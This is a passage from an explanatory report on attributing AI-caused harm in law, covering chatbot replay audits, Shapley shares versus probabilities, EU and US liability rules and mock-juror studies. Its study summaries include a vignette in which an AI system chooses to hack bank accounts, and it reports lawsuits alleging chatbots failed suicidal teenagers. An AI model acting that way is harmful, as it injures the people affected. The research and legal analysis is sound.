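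With a dozen documents or fewer, an auditor can often compute the full harm table and every measure that depends only on it. For larger collections, the auditor can still establish NESS causes by removing suspect documents as a group and restoring them one at a time. The auditor also needs the log to see which documents the chatbot opened.

Chatbots that vary their answers need repeated runs. *AUDITA* gives a rule for this. Run the chatbot n times with the suspected cause and n times without it, and accept the result only if the observed fall in the rate of harm exceeds the required fall by

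2 × √(ln(4/α) / (2n)),

where α is the acceptable chance of a false finding. With α at 5 percent and 100 runs of each version, this margin is about 0.30. Removing both publishers' documents lowers the probability of the wrong dose from 0.92 to 0.01 and passes easily. Removing only one lowers it from 0.92 to 0.90. Even if the auditor required no minimum fall, confirming such a small difference would take about 22,000 runs of each version.

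A more basic difficulty is that the company may have replaced the model before the lawsuit begins. AUDITA measures how closely a replay follows the recorded events, and the auditor can treat a low match as a sign that the replay no longer represents the original system.

The technical evidence for this type of audit is good. Researchers have repeatedly removed, covered or altered sources and measured the effect on an answer. But Yuan and colleagues' document questions and Kang and colleagues' trolley puzzle concern wrong or changed answers in tests. The patient's claim also depends on whether a nurse would have acted on a different answer, which these tests don't show.

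### Tracing harmful behavior to training data

Suppose the chatbot produced the wrong dose from what it learned in training, without being given a document. Each row of the harm table then requires training a new model, and for a large language model, even a few rows may cost more than the lawsuit is worth.

The table is much smaller if the parties are suppliers instead of individual texts. Suppose a model learns a false dose once it has seen it 1,000 times, and three suppliers each provide 600 copies. Any two suppliers are enough, as with the pushes on Paul's car. A full table requires eight versions of the model, or 40 training runs if the auditor trains each version five times to allow for chance. All three suppliers are NESS causes, each with a Shapley value of 1/3, though the model would still learn the false dose if any one of them were removed.

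If the suspected data entered only when a company adapted an existing base model, the auditor can keep the base model and repeat just the adaptation. This experiment is much more practical, but it can't divide responsibility among those who supplied the base model's data.

An *influence function* is a common shortcut that avoids retraining by using gradients to estimate how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. It has the same weakness as other slopes. In the example of the three suppliers, a small change to one supplier's data has no effect because the training data contains far more copies than necessary. A low influence score therefore doesn't rule out a supplier as a cause of the failure.

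If the chatbot could also draw on documents, Abbas and colleagues' substitution test can show whether it relied on its training instead, but not which supplier it learned the dose from.

The evidence is much weaker for failures of AI systems than for documents. Wang and Jia's experiments on the stability of data values scored small models by their accuracy, so they give little support for telling a court which supplier's data led a large language model to give a wrong dose.

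Retraining also addresses a slightly different question from the one in a lawsuit, because it shows what the training process tends to produce from different data, while the patient's injury came from one particular model. If three of five retrained models give the wrong dose, the auditor can report that rate but can't say which of the five the hospital's model would have resembled if trained on that data.

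### Harms that involve several agents or firms

An auditor can rerun software agents if the companies have kept the model versions, tools and settings, but the agents' reactions to one another make the results harder to interpret. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the man survives.

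Suppose a man is poisoned only because he has been given an antidote, and he survives. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the antidote is a cause of his survival, because he would have died if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote. But without the antidote, he would not have been poisoned. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes account of the information on which each agent acted. In a simulated card game, correcting for problems like this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on how responsibility was calculated. An auditor who replays a failure should therefore state whether the other agents could react or had to repeat what they did.

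Actual causation or the NESS test traced through the steps best suits an agent system with a complete record, because either can clear an agent whose work was never used. Exact calculation is possible only for small incidents. AUDITA took about a second with 8 interacting candidates and about a minute with 14, and each additional candidate roughly doubled the time.

Jiang and colleagues avoid replay by working from a single recorded run. A language model traces which agent produced each piece of information and which later text used it. Their program then finds the smallest groups of agents that could support the answer and calculates Shapley values from those groups. On medical questions, the method produced rankings that had an agreement of 0.814 with the full calculation, and it used about a seventh of the model calls. Because the method follows the information that was used, an unread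 document would get no share. Its accuracy depends on the language model's tracing, which an opposing expert could challenge.

Records can also be incomplete. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the communication between agents outside the record, AUDITA missed 15.7 percent of the responsibility, though it didn't reassign that share to others. It also lost its advantage on the old Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, naming the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 percent for language-model judges.

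All of AUDITA's tests were simulations, and none involved physical robots or commercial systems. An auditor can measure even less when a harm involves several firms. The auditor can rerun the chatbot with the dose checker on, but can't rerun the meeting at which D's managers decided to switch it off. Evidence of whether the managers would have left the checker on after a warning from its maker has to come from witnesses and internal emails.

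## What a court can do with an attribution score

In most civil claims, the injured person must show that the defendant's wrong was more likely than not a cause of the harm. If an expert report gives a company a Shapley value of 0.2, that score is the company's share of the harm, not a 20 percent chance that the company was a cause. The low score therefore doesn't by itself mean that the claim falls short of the standard.

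### A share is not a probability

Suppose five companies each had a duty to check a dose before it reached a patient, and all five skipped the check. Any one check would have caught the error. Each company is therefore a but-for cause, and since the facts are not in doubt, the probability that it was a cause is 100 percent. The Shapley value gives each company a share of 0.2, or $120,000 of a $600,000 loss.

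A lawyer for one of the companies might argue that 0.2 is less than 50 percent, so the company probably didn't cause the injury. The other four could argue the same, and the patient would recover nothing, although any of the five could have prevented the injury. Shapley shares of a single harm add up to 1, so if no share is negative, at most one party can have more than half. On the lawyer's reading, two equally important causes could never both count as causes of the harm.

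Now suppose that one of five suppliers delivered the wrong dose, the records are lost, and each is equally likely to have delivered it. The chance that a particular supplier was a cause really is 20 percent, and a claim against that supplier fails unless the court makes an exception for cases where nobody can tell which defendant made the delivery.

A chatbot whose answers vary from run to run can produce the same number in another way. Suppose it gives the wrong dose in 10 percent of runs without a certain document and in 30 percent with it. The removal test gives the document a score of 0.2. But we already know that the patient received the wrong dose. If the document never prevents a wrong answer, it accounts for 20 of every 30 wrong answers given with it, so the chance that it made the difference is about 67 percent.

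| Source of the 0.2 | Chance of being a cause | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one of five companies that skipped a check | 100% | yes |
| Chance that one of five suppliers delivered the dose | 20% | no |
| Rise in the rate of wrong answers, from 10% to 30% | about 67% | yes |

An auditor can also get 0.2 by multiplying a probability by a share of the loss. If a damaged log leaves a 40 percent chance that the chatbot opened A's document, and A would owe half the loss if it did, A's expected share is 0.2. The claim against A then fails, because 40 percent is too low to meet the standard of proof. The auditor should report the probability and the share separately.

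### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

An older chatbot could still come under the new rules if an update or continuous learning changes it substantially. The product then counts as newly marketed when the change happens, according to recital 40, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles in the Council of the EU's text of the directive.

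In the wrong-dose case, the most obvious defendant under the directive would be the chatbot's manufacturer, which the earlier calculations mostly treated as background. The patient would have to show that the chatbot was defective, perhaps because it was too easy to run without the checker. D would count as a manufacturer if it had built the chatbot for its own use, or had substantially modified it before putting it into service. Switching off the checker might not count as a substantial modification, because a company that supplies an off switch has presumably foreseen its use. The directive's definition of a product doesn't mention text, so publishers A and B may fall outside the directive. The patient could still sue them and D for negligence.

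Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

Under recital 42, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. This duty should cover logs, records of model versions and a list of the documents the chatbot opened. It is less clear that it covers a harm table, because making one requires running the chatbot in eight configurations, which produces new evidence. A patient might therefore get the log from the manufacturer but need a separate order for an expert to test the system.

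**Presumptions.** The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court presumes some of these in certain situations.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | What an attribution could add |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Nothing |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | Nothing |
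| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | Defect | A replay without the malfunction |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Results from similar incidents |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | An estimate of how likely the link is |

An overdose is the kind of harm that typically results when a dose checker doesn't work. If the patient proves that the checker had this defect, the court should presume that the defect caused the overdose, and the patient may not need an attribution score.

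The last row matters most for AI. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions claims that would require the injured person to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant then has to show only that the defect is a likely cause, although national courts often demand a high degree of probability. Repeated runs could provide that evidence, as in the 67 percent example. A Shapley share of any size couldn't, because it doesn't measure how likely it is that the defect caused the harm.

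Missing records can also help the claimant. If the law required a product to keep logs and the product had no way to do so, the court presumes that it was defective. Article 10 leaves open whether a presumed defect counts as "established" for the presumption of causation. If it does, the manufacturer of such a product could face both presumptions.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A log showing that the chatbot never used the faulty component would be strong evidence. So would a replay in which the patient gets the same wrong dose after the auditor has corrected the defect, but that is a but-for test, and the directive doesn't define the causal link. If a second defect would have caused the same injury, a removal score of zero should not rebut the presumption in a national court that accepts several sufficient causes. A small Shapley share doesn't rebut it either, because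 a party with a small share can still be a cause.

If two or more companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes. If the chatbot's manufacturer is liable and the publishers fall outside the directive, the manufacturer owes the patient the full $600,000, whatever share an auditor attributes to A and B.

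Shares matter when the manufacturer later seeks repayment from others under national law. Even then, a small software company may owe the manufacturer nothing if the two agreed to that in advance.

The injured person's own fault is different, because it can reduce or remove the compensation. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. But suppose an auditor adds the patient to the wrong-dose case as a fourth party, with no patient as the baseline. The patient is then as necessary for the injury as D and gets a Shapley value of 5/12. If a court deducted this share, the patient would lose $250,000 despite having done nothing wrong.

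### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. According to its explanatory memorandum, reproduced on EU Monitor, the directive would have covered national claims based mainly on fault, brought by any victim for any type of damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Negligence claims against defendants like A, B and D therefore depend on national rules of proof, without the presumptions the directive would have added.

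In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that act regulates AI systems, and rules for companies don't by themselves establish how an injured person can prove a claim for compensation.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm that occurs before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development as well.

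Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. The German parliament scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the bill had passed. Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Directives don't by themselves create obligations between private parties, so until Austria passes its law, an injured person there will have to rely mainly on existing Austrian rules.

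### American lawsuits over chatbots

No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products, as Nguyen and colleagues note. People who sue over chatbots therefore rely on general tort law, including its tests of causation.

Carro and Lagnado describe two lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025. Both teenagers had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, one on Character.AI and the other on ChatGPT, and had told it about suicidal thoughts. Their families blame the chatbots. Carro and Lagnado point out that parental oversight and the role of the authorities could also count as contributing factors.

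Those other factors don't defeat a but-for claim. The harder task for the families is to show that the death would probably not have happened if the chatbot had behaved as it should, for example by ending the conversation and directing the teenager to help. An auditor can rerun the conversation with a safeguard in place and show that the replies would have been different, but can't show this way whether those replies would have saved the teenager. That evidence has to come from messages, witnesses and medical experts.

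### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal jury in Miami divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of his car's automated driving system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

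In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensatory damages are Tesla's third of about $129 million in total losses.

The 33 percent was Tesla's share of responsibility, and it determined how much of the compensatory damages Tesla owed. If it had been the probability that Tesla was a cause, Tesla would have won.

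The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in support of Tesla's appeal:

- a location limit that would have kept Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to make sure the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

The business group argues that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them. This objection is to the baseline, because it concerns what the law required of Tesla. The group also emphasizes that McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's safety features. That could also be an objection on causation. If his foot would have overridden the proposed braking too, a car with that feature would still have crashed.

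Suppose, though, that any one of the three features would have prevented the crash. If an auditor treats McGee and Tesla as the two causes, both were necessary and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the auditor lists Tesla's three omissions separately, there are four necessary causes, so McGee's share falls to 1/4 and Tesla's total rises to 3/4. The jury's figure predictably matches neither result, because jurors also consider how badly each party behaved.

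In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in its latest update on July 9, 2026.

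### Getting a score admitted as evidence

Before an American jury can hear an attribution score, a judge has to admit it. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since December 2023, its wording has made clear that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

1. It will help the jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
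3. It comes from reliable methods.
4. It applies those methods reliably to the case.

"More likely than not" here refers to the conditions for admitting the testimony. Testimony can meet or fail those conditions whether the attribution score it reports is 0.2 or 0.9.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest for an attribution score to meet. The Shapley formula is reliable arithmetic, but the other side could object that the expert used the wrong baseline, listed the wrong parties or replayed a different version of the chatbot.

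Under Rule 403, a judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Nguyen and colleagues cite this rule to explain why jurors don't normally hear how much money a defendant has. The rule could also apply to a score that jurors are likely to mistake for a probability, although a clear explanation from the expert would often prevent the mistake.

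A company might instead offer a program's output without an expert to explain it. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the conditions of Rule 702 to such evidence, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would matter for methods that use a language model to read a log and identify what was at fault, since the other side can't cross-examine the model.

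### How mock jurors divide fault when the AI can't pay

In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. When they had to divide the fault again, this time leaving out the AI, they often assigned more of it to the victim or user.

Some of that increase is arithmetic, because removing the AI left its share to be divided among the other parties. Three participants began with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One later gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another answered 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user, which keeps their original proportions. But the third answered 25, 30 and 45, so the deployer's share fell even though there was one fewer party to share the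 fault.

In 26 of the 95 cases that allowed this comparison, the victim and the user together gained noticeably more of the fault than their original proportions would explain. On a $600,000 loss, raising the victim's fault from 10 to 25 percent would cost the victim $90,000 under a rule that deducts the victim's share. Every participant was first able to blame the AI, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide the fault if they never had that option.

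The researchers also tested whether people change their findings to get the result they want. Some participants learned about a rule with a liability threshold and saw a calculator that converted their percentages into dollars. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who hadn't learned the rule. Overall, learning the rule made a finding on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 7.6).

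A few of the changes were suspiciously exact. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent, just enough to make the deployer liable for the whole loss. The participant justified this by assuming that the deployer had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which was not in the case description.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. This would help a victim when the user has no money, but not in the 23 of 97 verdicts that assigned extra fault only to the victim.

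Participants agreed more about the order of fault than about its size. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party's share of the fault was at least as large in 84.0 percent of pairs, compared with 57.6 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. When the answers were the same for both parties, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37.3 percent of pairs, compared with 26.9 percent by chance.

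### Causal judgments about people and AI systems

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with British and American participants, using versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. One study varied how much the AI decided for itself. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100.

| Who decided what | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
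| The user asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 |

The paper reports recruiting 159 people for this study but includes 162 in the analysis, and doesn't explain the difference. Three extra participants could hardly have produced such large gaps between the ratings.

In another study, the AI gave the orders and a person carried them out. Participants' average causal rating for the order to hack the accounts was 82 when a person gave it and 56 when an AI did. For carrying out the order, the rating was 84 for a person and 62 for an AI. Their estimates of how likely the loss would have been without each act changed much less, from 24 to 31 for the order and from 22 to 23 for carrying it out. The causal ratings therefore depended on whether a human or an AI had acted, even when participants thought the loss depended on the act about equally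 in both cases.

Describing the same system in more detail also changed the ratings. The user's rating was 50.9 in the version where the AI chose the hacking, but 25.0 when the story described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool. The Shapley value also falls, from 1/2 with two necessary parties to 1/3 with three. However, the two ratings come from different studies, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the participants.

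### Should ordinary judgment bind a technical method?

Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, which is a good reason to take ordinary judgment seriously. People's reactions to particular cases have exposed faults in formal definitions, such as the failure to distinguish a document the chatbot used from one it never opened. An auditor should likewise check the baseline when a method charges $250,000 to the maker of a language model that worked properly.

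An auditor shouldn't adjust a method until it reproduces people's ratings. The method would then have to score the same order differently depending on whether a person or an AI gave it, even if the harm depended equally on the order in both cases. It might also have to raise the victim's share because the AI can't pay, even though the victim's actions were the same. Carro and Lagnado describe their work as an account of how people judge, not how they should judge.

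The participants in both experiments also worked alone and read short stories. A real jury hears evidence from both sides and discusses it, which might correct some of these patterns or strengthen them.

To determine factual cause, the attribution method should use the legal test that applies to the claim. If A is a cause under that test, the auditor should report it as one, even if most people would blame only D.

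Ordinary judgment matters more in setting percentages of fault, because the law asks jurors to weigh how badly each party behaved. Even there, an auditor can't use it to decide whether D's causal share should be 2/3, under the Shapley value, or 3/5, under the rescaled Banzhaf value. Those shares differ by less than seven points, but in Nguyen and colleagues' study, most pairs of parties that participants described in the same way received shares more than ten points apart.
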